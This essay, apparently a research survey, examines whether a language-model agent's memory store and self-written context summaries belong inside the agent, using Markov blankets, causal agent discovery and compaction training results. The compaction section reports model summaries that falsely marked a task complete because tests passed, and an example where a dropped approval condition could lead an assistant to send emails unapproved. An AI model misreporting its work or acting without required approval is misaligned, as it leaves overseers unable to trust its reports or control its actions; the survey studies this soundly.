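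A Markov blanket can also be drawn around the model and store together over a whole run of calls. It consists of the complete series of observations from the world and actions on it. Writes to the store and text retrieved from it are now internal to the system. The Markov blanket condition holds if only the model's writes change the store, and if the store's starting contents are either independent of the world or known.

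But the model alone also has a blanket over the same run, made up of every context window and every output, so the length of the period doesn't decide where the store belongs. The two blankets differ in whether retrieved text and memory writes cross them.

In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) draw a similar network for agents in general and put the changing memory inside the agent. The agent has a read-only memory for its fixed rule of behaviour and a read-write memory for its record of the past. In a language-model agent, the weights would be the read-only memory and the store would be the read-write memory.

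### One remembered bit

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, measured in bits, and H(X | Y) is what remains once Y is known. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss on Monday and writes it to its store. On Thursday, with the coin out of sight, the agent copies the stored bit as its action. The table also gives the figures for an agent that misreads the bit one time in ten.

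| Quantity, in bits | Perfect copying | Right nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the action | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty once the coin is known | 0 | 0.469 |
| **Shared by action and coin, store left out** | **1** | **0.531** |
| Uncertainty once the store is known | 0 | 0.469 |
| Uncertainty once the store and the coin are known | 0 | 0.469 |
| **Shared by action and coin, given the store** | **0** | **0** |

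If the store is left out, Thursday's action depends on Monday's coin flip in a way that nothing visible on Thursday explains. Once the store's contents are known, the flip gives no further information about the action, even when the agent makes mistakes, because the mistakes are unrelated to the flip.

The mutual information of zero is consistent with placing the store either inside the agent or in its environment, because both framings give every trajectory the same probability and therefore the same mutual information between any two variables.

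The calculation does show whether a memory has kept what is needed for prediction. Fiderer and colleagues define the predictive gap as the information that past observations and actions carry about the next observation beyond what the memory holds. If Friday's observation will show the coin again, the gap is 0 bits for an agent that saved the result and 1 bit for an agent that didn't.

### A fact that is no longer visible

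Suppose Acme was equally likely to prefer email or phone, and the assistant's file correctly records whichever one Acme named in an earlier conversation. On Wednesday the assistant works on an unrelated invoice, and nothing it observes or does that day bears on Acme. The file and the customer still share 1 bit of information, because the recorded preference and the actual one each determine the other. If the store is inside the agent, Wednesday's observation and action therefore don't separate the agent from the world as a Markov blanket would.

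Rosas and colleagues give the general rule that, for a blanket at a single instant, the inside can't share more information with the outside than it shares with the blanket. Here the file shares 1 bit with the customer and 0 bits with the blanket, which breaks this rule. Such blankets therefore rule out old memories that are not caused by a present sensation and do not cause a present action. *Embracing sensorimotor history* (Virgo, Rosas and Biehl, 2022) gives the example of a friend's phone number on a piece of paper. Someone memorises the number and puts the paper in a box. The person's head and the box then hold the same number, but nothing on the blanket accounts for the match.

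Virgo and colleagues trace the problem to the usual diagram of an agent and its environment, a loop of arrows that looks like a Bayesian network but isn't one, because Bayesian networks can't contain loops. Drawing a separate copy of each variable for every moment removes the loop. It also shows that the present internal and external states have common causes in the past, and that the present observation and action don't block the dependence those causes create. The full history of observations and actions does block it, provided the starting states are independent or known. In the Acme case, that history includes Monday's message, and given that message, the file and the customer share 0 bits of information.

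An instantaneous blanket fits a language model alone, because the model keeps nothing between calls, but fails when the store is included. The fault is in the instantaneous definition, which also fails for a recurrent network that stores a fact in its hidden state and for a person who remembers a phone number. The failure is therefore not a reason to leave the store outside the agent. Even the model alone fits only because its weights are treated as fixed. Anyone who treats the weights as variables has to include the training data in the history, since the weights also hold facts about the world.

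The free energy principle has relied on the instantaneous condition in a steady state, where the probabilities no longer change with time. According to Virgo and colleagues, *Memory and Markov Blankets* (Parr, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) discusses how inside and outside can be dependent while a system is still settling, even if they are independent in its steady state. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that the principle's most interesting applications would then be away from the steady state, where it would have no Markov blankets. The argument about settling also wouldn't cover an agent that keeps its notes up to date as its customers' preferences change, because its store and the world would stay correlated however long it ran.

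Two newer definitions avoid the problem. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) and *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) define the blanket over whole paths, so that b covers everything that crossed the boundary during a period. Rosas and colleagues compress the history instead. Their causal blanket keeps only the differences in the agent's past that change predictions about the environment's next step, and vice versa. They prove that any division of a system into two parts has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabelling. The method is therefore very general, but a causal blanket exists whether we count the store as part of the agent or part of the environment.

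They do offer a way to compare divisions, which is to measure the information the two parts share in the next step beyond what their joint past explains. A perfect fit scores 0. Suppose a model writes a random bit to its store, and a log records the write and the changed file as one step. The score is 1 bit if the store is outside the agent and 0 if it is inside. If the log records the changed file one step after the write, the score is 0 in both cases. Rosas and colleagues warn that recording a system too coarsely can produce correlations of this kind. The preferred boundary for a memory store could therefore depend on how often the log records the system's state.

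### A second writer

Suppose Acme changes its mind on Wednesday, with either preference equally likely, and a colleague updates the file. The agent has seen none of this, so its full history of observations and actions carries no information about the new preference, while the file carries 1 bit. The run-long blanket around the model and store has failed because the world has influenced the store by a route that bypasses the agent's observations.

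Adding the colleague's edit to the blanket as another sensory variable brings the shared information back to 0. A version history like the one in Claude Managed Agents would supply a record of the edit. Alternatively, the store can be placed outside the blanket. A blanket around the model alone holds despite the edit, because the edited sentence can reach the model only as retrieved text.

A second reader causes the same problem in the other direction. Suppose the model picks a random code word and saves it, and another program reads the file and publishes the word. The store and the world now share the word, even though it appears in none of the agent's observations or its own actions on the world. What the program reads therefore has to join the blanket as an active variable. A store that many agents read and write can still have a blanket, but each user adds variables to it.

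### Blankets as the edges of minds

Some philosophers and scientists have made much stronger claims about blankets. *Multiscale integration*, by Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, calls a blanket an "existential boundary" and identifies a cell's blanket with its outer membrane. In 2021, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein proposed using blankets to mark the boundary of the mind, which they consider negotiable. They presented this as a precise criterion that, unlike its rivals, doesn't beg the question in disputes over cases such as Otto's notebook.

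Clark, who invented Otto with Chalmers, wrote in 2017 that Markov blankets can move over time and that a creature can have several at once. He described people as experts at "knitting their own Markov blankets". On this view, an agent's boundary could include a store during a session that uses it and exclude it during one that doesn't. *The Markov blankets of life* also describes blankets nested within blankets, so a model could have its own blanket inside a larger one around the model and its store.

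Bruineberg and colleagues object that this treats a property of a model as a boundary in nature, like expecting to find a map's contour lines on the ground. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket", and argue that the success of Pearl blankets is not evidence for Friston blankets.

Their main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles in a fluid gather into a clump. To find the clump's blanket, Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and traced their parents, children and co-parents. The result looks like a cell membrane, but Friston chose the number eight and left the particles' mechanical forces out of the record, and other choices would have put the blanket elsewhere.

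Co-parents cause a further difficulty. A doctor's hammer and a patient's motor command to kick can both make the same spinal neurons fire. The hammer is therefore a co-parent of the command and belongs to its blanket, although nobody thinks the hammer is part of the patient. Similarly, if a diagram omits a model's output and draws an arrow straight from the model to a memory file, a colleague's edit to the file becomes a co-parent and joins the model's blanket. Adding the output to the diagram removes the edit from the blanket, even though the system hasn't changed.

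The article appeared with 35 commentaries, several of which defended Markov blankets. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff replied that one can believe in the boundaries that blankets pick out without believing that blankets are physical objects. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) see a continuum between useful tool and real boundary, which Bruineberg and colleagues partly accept. In contrast, *There is no “inference within a model”* argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head.

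Sprevak's reply, the most relevant to memory stores, is that blankets depend on prior assumptions but are not therefore arbitrary. A person's mean coffee consumption is real, even though someone must first decide how to count cups. Similarly, an investigator must decide what kind of agent to study before asking where it ends, and should expect different kinds of agent to have overlapping boundaries.

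This seems right, but it means that Markov blankets, like the control test, can't be used to choose between the framings, because someone has to decide what the agent is before looking for its blanket. The blanket can then be used to check the chosen boundary. If a store and the world still share information after every recorded observation and action has been taken into account, the record is missing a channel, perhaps a second writer to the store.

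### Use on language-model agents

No published work appears to apply the method to a language-model agent and its memory store. The closest is Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, a theory paper without experiments. It models a user and a computer as two agents, each with its own blanket and each part of the other's environment. In another arrangement, an interface agent sits between the user and an existing system, much as a harness sits between a model and everything else. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) notes that researchers who build artificial agents of this kind have to design the blanket themselves.

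A test on a real agent would take many runs, because a single run gives only one value for each variable, which isn't enough to estimate a probability. Long texts make estimation harder because almost no two are alike. To keep the test manageable, an experimenter could follow the one-bit example by putting a randomly chosen preference into Monday's conversation, repeating the run a few hundred times, and calculating how much information about the preference reaches Thursday's action with and without the store's contents taken into account.

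## Causal experiments that locate the agent

A Markov blanket describes which variables in a system are independent of which others as the system normally runs. An experimenter can learn more by changing how the world works and seeing what behaves differently as a result. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently.

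A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The definition doesn't require anyone to know in advance what is making the decisions, so it is a promising test for a memory store.

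### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. It finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and with probability 0.3 if it chooses left.

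Three object-level variables describe a single trial: the mouse's decision, its position and its utility. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on the others. The mechanism is p for the position, q for the utility, and the mouse's decision rule for the decision.

Suppose the experimenter changes q from 0.9 to 0.1. Choosing left now succeeds with probability 0.7, so a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It can learn this through repeated trials, but only if the change lasts. A mechanism intervention therefore applies to every trial, and the experimenter measures the mouse's rule after the rule has settled. An object-level intervention, such as carrying the mouse to the left square once, affects a single trial, so a mouse that learns only from earlier trials can't adapt to it.

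The full procedure has four steps:

1. Pick two variables and hold all the others fixed, including their mechanisms. Vary one of the pair, and draw an arrow from it to the other if the other responds.
2. Find the terminal arrows. An arrow between two mechanisms is terminal if it survives when the experimenter disconnects the variable at its tail from everything that variable affects, and vanishes when the experimenter does the same to the variable at its head.
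3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves it. Any other variable is a chance variable.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows link them, directly or through other decisions and utilities.

For the mouse, arrows run to the decision rule from both p and q. The arrow from q is terminal because nothing depends on the utility, so there is nothing to disconnect. The mouse stops responding to q if its choice no longer affects its position. The arrow from p is not terminal, because the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The position is therefore a chance variable, which matters to the mouse only as a means to the cheese.

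Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its inputs. Their later *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* accordingly limits the method to finding agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

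### A store that flips bits

The same procedure applies to the agent that records Monday's coin toss and acts on the stored bit on Thursday. Suppose it now earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the coin, and the store flips the bit with probability 0.1. The object-level variables are the coin, the write, the stored bit, the action and the reward. The store's mechanism is the flip probability, the write's mechanism is a writer's decision rule, and the action's mechanism is a reader's decision rule.

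Suppose the experimenter fixes the reader so that it always copies the stored bit. A writer that records the coin faithfully then succeeds with probability 0.9. The experimenter then raises the flip probability to 0.9 and leaves it there. A writer that adapts will record the opposite of what it sees. The store flips most of these bits back, so the success rate stays at 0.9. If the writer keeps recording the coin faithfully, its success rate falls to 0.1.

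The table shows why the reader has to stay fixed.

| Writer | Reader | Success rate, flip probability 0.1 | Success rate, flip probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Copies | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Inverts | Copies | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Copies | Inverts | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Inverts | Inverts | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the reader could adapt, it might start inverting what it reads. The writer would then do best to change nothing, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the writer cannot adapt. If both adapted at once, their corrections would cancel out. In a language-model agent, the same weights usually both write and read, so the experimenter would have to replace the reader with a short program that copies the bit.

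If the writer adapts, the causal graph has an arrow from the flip probability to the writer's rule. This arrow is not terminal, because the writer has no reason to respond to the flips if Thursday's action doesn't depend on the stored bit. The terminal arrow runs from the reward to the writer's rule. If the experimenter instead rewards a mismatch, the writer inverts what it records, unless its writes no longer affect what is stored. The write is therefore a decision, and the reward is its utility.

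The store is a chance variable. Its flip probability stays where the experimenter set it, however the reward changes, so no arrow enters its mechanism and it is not a decision. The only arrow leaving its mechanism goes to the writer's rule and is not terminal, so the store is not a utility either.

This result doesn't establish the outside framing, though it appears to favour it. The procedure assigns only decisions and utilities to agents, and leaves every chance variable unassigned, including those that most people would place inside an agent. For example, the signal in a wire between a robot's camera and its controller would be a chance variable if engineers had fixed how the wire behaves. The experiment shows that the store doesn't adapt by itself, but the store could still be part of something that does.

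### Monday's session and Thursday's session

If the experimenter fixes the writer and lets the reader adapt, the procedure also classifies Thursday's action as a decision. Terminal arrows then run from the same reward to both decision rules, so the procedure assigns Monday's write and Thursday's action to the same agent.

Separate rewards can split the sessions into two agents. Suppose Monday's session is rewarded for a tidy note, Thursday's is rewarded for matching the coin, and training credits each session only with its own reward. Changing Thursday's reward then has no effect on how the model writes on Monday, so no terminal arrow connects the sessions and they count as two agents. If training gives Monday's write enough credit for Thursday's success to change what the model writes, the sessions count as one agent again.

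The number of agents identified also depends on how detailed the causal model is. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which an actor follows the advice of a critic, and the critic tries to predict the reward. The actor and critic have different utilities, so the analysis identifies them as two agents. In a coarser model that leaves out the critic and its advice, the whole system is one agent. If an AI agent's notes are scored separately from its answers, the system could likewise count as two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model.

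A shared reward is also a weak reason for treating separate sessions as one agent. In an assistance game, a human and a robot share one utility, but only the human knows what it depends on. The procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues call incorrect. They suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might distinguish the human from the robot. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as having sufficient recall if the arrows between its own decision rules never form a loop.

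In the coin example they do form a loop, because whether the writer should invert depends on whether the reader does, and vice versa. Requiring sufficient recall would therefore split Monday's and Thursday's sessions into separate agents, even with a perfectly reliable store, because the two still have to agree on what a 1 means. The loop would disappear if Thursday's session could also see Monday's coin and Monday's write. Under this requirement, the number of agents would therefore depend on how much the store holds, with one agent for a full transcript and two for a one-bit note.

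Fox and colleagues allow a single agent to be forgetful or absent-minded, rather than splitting it in this way. A forgetful agent loses an observation or the result of an earlier decision. An absent-minded agent can't tell whether it has already made a decision, so it has to use the same decision rule each time, like a language model that receives the same context in two calls. In a standard example, a driver earns 0 for taking the first exit from a highway, 4 for taking the second and 1 for taking neither, but can't tell the exits apart. The best policy is to leave at each exit with probability 1/3, which earns 4/3 on average. With one reliable bit to record passing the first exit, the driver could earn 4.

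Fox and colleagues also point out, as does *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), that a team with a common goal and imperfect communication can be modelled as one agent with imperfect recall. The two sessions could therefore be one forgetful agent or two agents with the same goal. Kenton and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish these descriptions, since the decision rules respond to the same changes in both.

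### Models with fixed weights

A deployed model's weights don't change, so it may not be able to adapt at all. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, a thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent but not, in general, the policy it produces.

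This puts the boundary in an odd place for an agent with a memory store. If the store flipped nine bits in ten, a model trained with it from the start would learn to invert its writes, but a model trained with a normal store and then given this one would succeed only one time in ten. The agent would therefore include the training process, which ended before anyone used the model, but not the notes the model wrote during use, which would be a chance variable.

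Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, discusses such cases in the comments on zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum post about the paper. Everitt thinks a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers, while "proper agents" can adapt by themselves, as humans do in a new environment.

Like a human, a language model can be told about a change. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, tested this with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user also said that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues contrast this with a video game policy trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. When researchers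 placed the coin in front of the player, the policy still ran to the end.

In the flipped-bit experiment, the experimenter could add a line to the model's instructions saying that the store reverses nine bits in ten. A capable model would then write the opposite bit and succeed nine times in ten, with its weights unchanged. Whether this counts as adapting depends on how we treat the added line. If it is another observation, the model has one fixed rule that covers both cases, and its mechanism hasn't changed. But if the line is only a way to inform the model of the intervention, the rule that determines which bit it writes for each coin result has changed.

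It seems better to count this as adapting. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually adapt once informed of a change, and they mention natural language as an easy way to inform them. Almost any learner can also be described as following a fixed rule, so if that ruled out adaptation, almost no learner could adapt. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent's state to include its memory, weights and update rules, and defines its policy as a function of that state. On this definition, even a model in the middle of training has a fixed policy, and only its state changes.

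However, a false notice would mislead a model that relies on it. Given the same notice and a normal store, the model would invert its writes and succeed only one time in ten. In a stricter test, the experimenter would give no notice but let the model read back what it writes. Suppose the model makes three test writes, each of which the store flips independently with probability 0.9, and goes by the majority. It reaches the right conclusion with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. Its success rate is 0.972 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.1, or about 0.88.

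The model's context window holds what it has learned about the store, and the harness clears that window at the end of the session. To keep this knowledge, the model has to save it, perhaps in a second file that works normally. Only the weights and that file together adapt from one session to the next. Kenton and colleagues' definition therefore gives a reason to count the second file as part of the agent, even though the store that flips bits remains a chance variable.

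This example also bears on an objection Ryan Carey raises in the comments on the post. The procedure works only after someone has separated the mechanisms from the object-level variables, and Carey doubts that there is a right way to do this for a physical system. Everitt replies that repeated games provide a natural division. The paper's appendix describes an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward, and whose decision rule in round 2 depends on what happened in round 1. A single file of notes can fall on both sides of this division, since it can contain both "the coin came up heads", which concerns one round, and "this store inverts bits", which affects the decision rule in every later round.

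Adaptation may also be a matter of degree. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to which changes. A training run, a model that keeps notes and a model that forgets everything after each session can all adapt, but over different periods.

### A graded measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise Kenton and colleagues' method because it gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand. Their alternative measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a variable by assuming that it pursues a given utility with some level of skill. For a choice between two options, the score runs from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time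 scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. A variable that can't affect the utility scores 0.

When the reader copies the stored bit, a writer that always records the coin correctly scores 0.69 if the store flips bits with probability 0.1. It also scores 0.69 at a flip probability of 0.9, where it nearly always fails, because the measure treats reliably getting the worst result as just as goal-directed as reliably getting the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make scores for reliable failure negative. At a flip probability of 0.5, the writer can't affect the result, so it scores 0.

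The store scores well if the stored bit is treated as the decision. A store that keeps nine bits in ten scores 0.693 − 0.325, or about 0.37, which is more than the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A perfectly reliable disk would get the maximum score. This is because the measure depends on behaviour under one set of conditions, where a good disk behaves exactly like something trying to help the reader. Kenton and colleagues' experiment can distinguish the two by changing the reward, because a disk wouldn't start flipping bits in response.

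### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal.
2. Most systems have several plausible boundaries. The boundary of a person holding a stick, for example, might or might not include the stick.
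3. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
4. Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have exactly that as its goal, so someone has to choose which goals count as meaningful.
5. A policy that responds to its inputs may count as adaptive, or as non-adaptive because it always responds to the same input in the same way. Someone has to choose which changes in behaviour count.
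6. Whether a system has agency therefore depends on these choices, which together make up the reference frame.

The memory store is a good test of the third step. Kenton and colleagues have a similar example involving a thermometer, its blueprint and the accuracy of its readings. The thermometer can be a chance variable, a decision or a utility, depending on which of the others the model includes. In the coin example, the same is true of the stored bit:

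| Variables in the model, besides the coin | Label of the write | Label of the stored bit |
|---|---|---|
| Write, stored bit, action, reward | Decision | Chance |
| Stored bit, action, reward | Not in the model | Decision |
| Write, stored bit | Decision | Utility |
| Stored bit | Not in the model | Chance, with no agent present |

If the causal model leaves out the write, the stored bit's mechanism covers the whole route from the coin to the disk, including the language model's choice of what to write. This mechanism responds to the reward, so the stored bit becomes a decision. The inside framing removes the write in the same way, by summing over it. If the causal model has no variables after the stored bit, the writer seems to have the goal of getting the right bit onto the disk.

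*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) defines agency through interventions but also leaves the boundary to the investigator, who sets it as part of the experimental specification. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) observes that agent and environment are formally interchangeable in a common class of models. It instead draws the boundary between levels within the system, and treats the agent's body and the environment together as the lower level.

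Abel and colleagues are right that the result depends on the choice of variables, but calling such choices arbitrary seems too strong. Once an experimenter has chosen the variables and how to set and measure each one, the writer's success rate is 0.9 or 0.1 no matter who runs the experiment. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a reference frame to later work.

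Researchers can also have good reasons to choose one set of variables over another. Kenton and colleagues advise including only variables that someone can clearly measure and set. A file on disk qualifies, and so does a model's request to change the file, because the harness can record or replace that request. Someone investigating a wrong bit in the file needs both variables, because a causal model that omits the request can't show whether the language model or the disk caused the error.

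## Context compaction and summaries an agent writes for itself

A file on disk is separate from the model's request to change it. With context compaction, there is much less separation between the memory and the model's output, because the model normally writes the summary that replaces the history. That summary is then most of what the model reads in its next call, and the text it replaced is usually gone.

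### The procedure

Suppose a salesperson asks the assistant to write to a hundred customers, and adds that it must not send anything until she has approved the drafts. After several hours, the context window is nearly full of customer records, searches and half-finished emails. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe a typical procedure for what happens next:

1. The harness checks how much room is left. In their experiments, compaction began when fewer than 10,240 tokens remained out of a budget of 64,000 or 80,000.
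2. It adds a fixed instruction to the end of the history. The instruction repeats the original task and asks for a summary that covers, among other things, errors, pending work and all the user's messages.
3. The model generates the summary in the same way as any other output.
4. The harness builds a new context from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary, and the last two exchanges with the environment, which it copies word for word.
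5. The model carries on. A fixed message explains that the earlier conversation ran out of context and tells the model to continue "without asking any further questions".

In a longer session the harness repeats all this, and the next summary has to cover the previous one as well as everything since.

Mistakes are easier to recover from with a searchable store than with compaction. The model usually decides when to write to the store, a new note doesn't change the old ones, and a note the model overlooks remains available for later searches. Compaction usually happens because the context window is full, whatever the model is doing at the time. If the summary leaves out the salesperson's condition and nobody saved it elsewhere, no later search will find it.

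How much the model can lose depends on what the harness copies unchanged. In Li and colleagues' procedure, the user's original request reaches the new context only through the summary. The training methods in *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) and *SuffiCE* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) always keep the task description. With either method, the salesperson's condition would survive if she included it in her first message, but could still disappear if she added it an hour later.

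### An output that becomes the next input

Write h for the history, q for the request to summarise it, m for the summary and a for the next action. Leaving aside the text that the harness copies unchanged, the probability of this stretch of the session contains the product

π(m | h, q) · π(a | m)

The same model weights generate both the summary and the output that follows it, and the harness only copies the summary into the new context. If the context is part of the environment, the summary is an action, because the model samples it from its policy, and the new context is the observation that follows. If the context is the agent's internal state, the agent has written its own next state.

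Both descriptions also fit a notes file, but compaction is a harder case because the summary may be the model's only source for everything except the last few exchanges. With a notes file, the model can often check a doubtful note against the rest of the conversation.

A summary also resembles the free bits in Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, because the model can record something that hasn't happened. Li and colleagues found summaries in which the model recorded a task as complete because the tests had passed, although the program still broke an explicit requirement. In another case, a summary described an old database failure as current, so the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

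Developers differ on whether the summary belongs to the agent or to its environment. MiniMax draws the boundary between the two at the model's generation interface and counts context management as part of the environment. In some of its web-search tests, the harness dropped all earlier replies and tool results once they filled 30 per cent of the context window, without any input from the model. But a summary that the model writes itself is also an output at that interface, so MiniMax's boundary leaves open whether training should treat the summary as the model's action or as a change in its environment.

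When a separate model writes the summaries, it is more natural to see them as part of the agent's environment. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small model only to compress other agents' histories. During training, they hide half of the blocks in a history and ask a second model to reconstruct them from the summary and the remaining text. The summariser earns more reward when the reconstruction is accurate and complete, and less when the summary is long. The agent that will use the summaries plays no part in this training.

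Recursive Language Models, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed in 2025, leave the input unchanged. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that loads the whole prompt as a variable in a programming session, where the model inspects it by running code and can call itself on parts of it. The prompt would normally be the model's observation, but here it is part of the environment's state, and the model observes only what its code returns. The model can still fail to look at an instruction, but the instruction remains in the variable.

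The limits of compaction matter most when an answer depends on the whole input. Salle and colleagues cite a GPT-5 agent with compaction that scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, but only 0.1 on a task where almost every line of the input affects the answer.

### Training the summary as an action

Li and colleagues first measured how much the summary matters. They kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. On 200 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the agent fixed 49.0 per cent with the weakest summariser, 50.5 per cent with its own summaries and 55.5 per cent with the best summariser.

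They then trained models to act and summarise together. The models were rewarded only for completing the task, and training used the score-function method to apply this reward to both their summaries and their ordinary actions.

Training processes each stretch between compactions separately, so if it placed the final reward at the end of every stretch, an early summary would get credit as if success had followed immediately. To correct for this, Li and colleagues multiply the credit for each stretch by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of tokens the model generated in later stretches and λ is a second discount, used when estimating credit. If γλ were 0.9999, a summary followed by 10,000 more tokens would keep about 37 per cent of its credit. Without this correction, the larger of their two models scored 63.0 on SWE-bench Verified instead of 66.4.

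One of their comparisons nearly tests the two treatments of a summary against each other. In one version, the model worked from its own summaries but training ignored the summary tokens, as if the summaries had come from outside. The full version trained on those tokens too. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with compaction on in every case. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of command-line tasks.

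| Model and benchmark | Before training | Summaries left out of training | Summaries included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 50.5 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 59.8 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3 | 21.7 | 26.2 |

Including the summaries in training helped each time, though on SWE-bench Verified the gain was close to the variation between runs. The summaries changed even when training left them out, because the same weights write the summaries and the code. GLM-4.5-Air's summaries became shorter in that case, and longer and more detailed when training included them.

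Cursor, which makes a code editor, also trains its Composer model to summarise its own work as part of reinforcement learning, according to an account by Cassano and Rush that Salle and colleagues cite.

### Rewarding a summary for preserving behaviour

A single reward at the end of a task is as imprecise for summaries as it was for AtomMem's notes. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a more direct signal, based on the idea that a good summary should leave the agent's behaviour as it would have been with the full history. After each compaction, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to its next tokens in the two contexts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

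D = Σₐ π(a | compacted) · ln[π(a | compacted) / π(a | full)]

Suppose the assistant, with its full history, would ask the salesperson for approval with probability 0.9 and send the email with probability 0.1. With the summary, which has dropped her condition, each probability is 0.5. If each choice is a single token, the distortion is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A summary that left the probabilities unchanged would have a distortion of 0.

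Training uses this quantity both to reward summaries that cause little distortion and to push the model's later actions towards what it would have done with the full history. In the example, the action signal is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 if the assistant asks, which favours asking, and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 if it sends, which discourages sending. The action signal can't restore a condition that is no longer in the context. At best it can teach the assistant a general habit of asking before it sends anything, whether or not a particular user wanted that.

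Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with a working context of 32,000 tokens. Compared with training on the task reward alone, the method raised accuracy from 58.2 to 62.8 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus and from 46.8 to 51.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. A model trained with a 128,000-token window and no compaction scored 63.8 and 55.5 per cent. The SWE-bench result is more reliable, because scores on BrowseComp-Plus varied by several points between runs.

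Neither signal worked as well alone as the two did together. Rewarding only the summaries lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score to 56.7, while training only the later actions raised it to 60.3. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the model using its summaries better, not just from writing better ones.

Xue and colleagues train an agent to summarize its own history by measuring how well the summary predicts what the agent did with the full history. When the context window fills up, the agent writes a summary but works from the full history for three more turns before the harness applies the summary. The reward is the log-probability of those three turns given the summary minus their log-probability given the full history. For example, if the agent's only action was to ask for approval, with probability 0.9 given the full history and 0.5 given the summary, the reward is ln 0.5 − ln 0.9,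 or about −0.59. A model could earn a perfect score by copying out its entire history, so the researchers add a penalty on summary length that begins at 512 tokens and reaches its maximum at 1,024.

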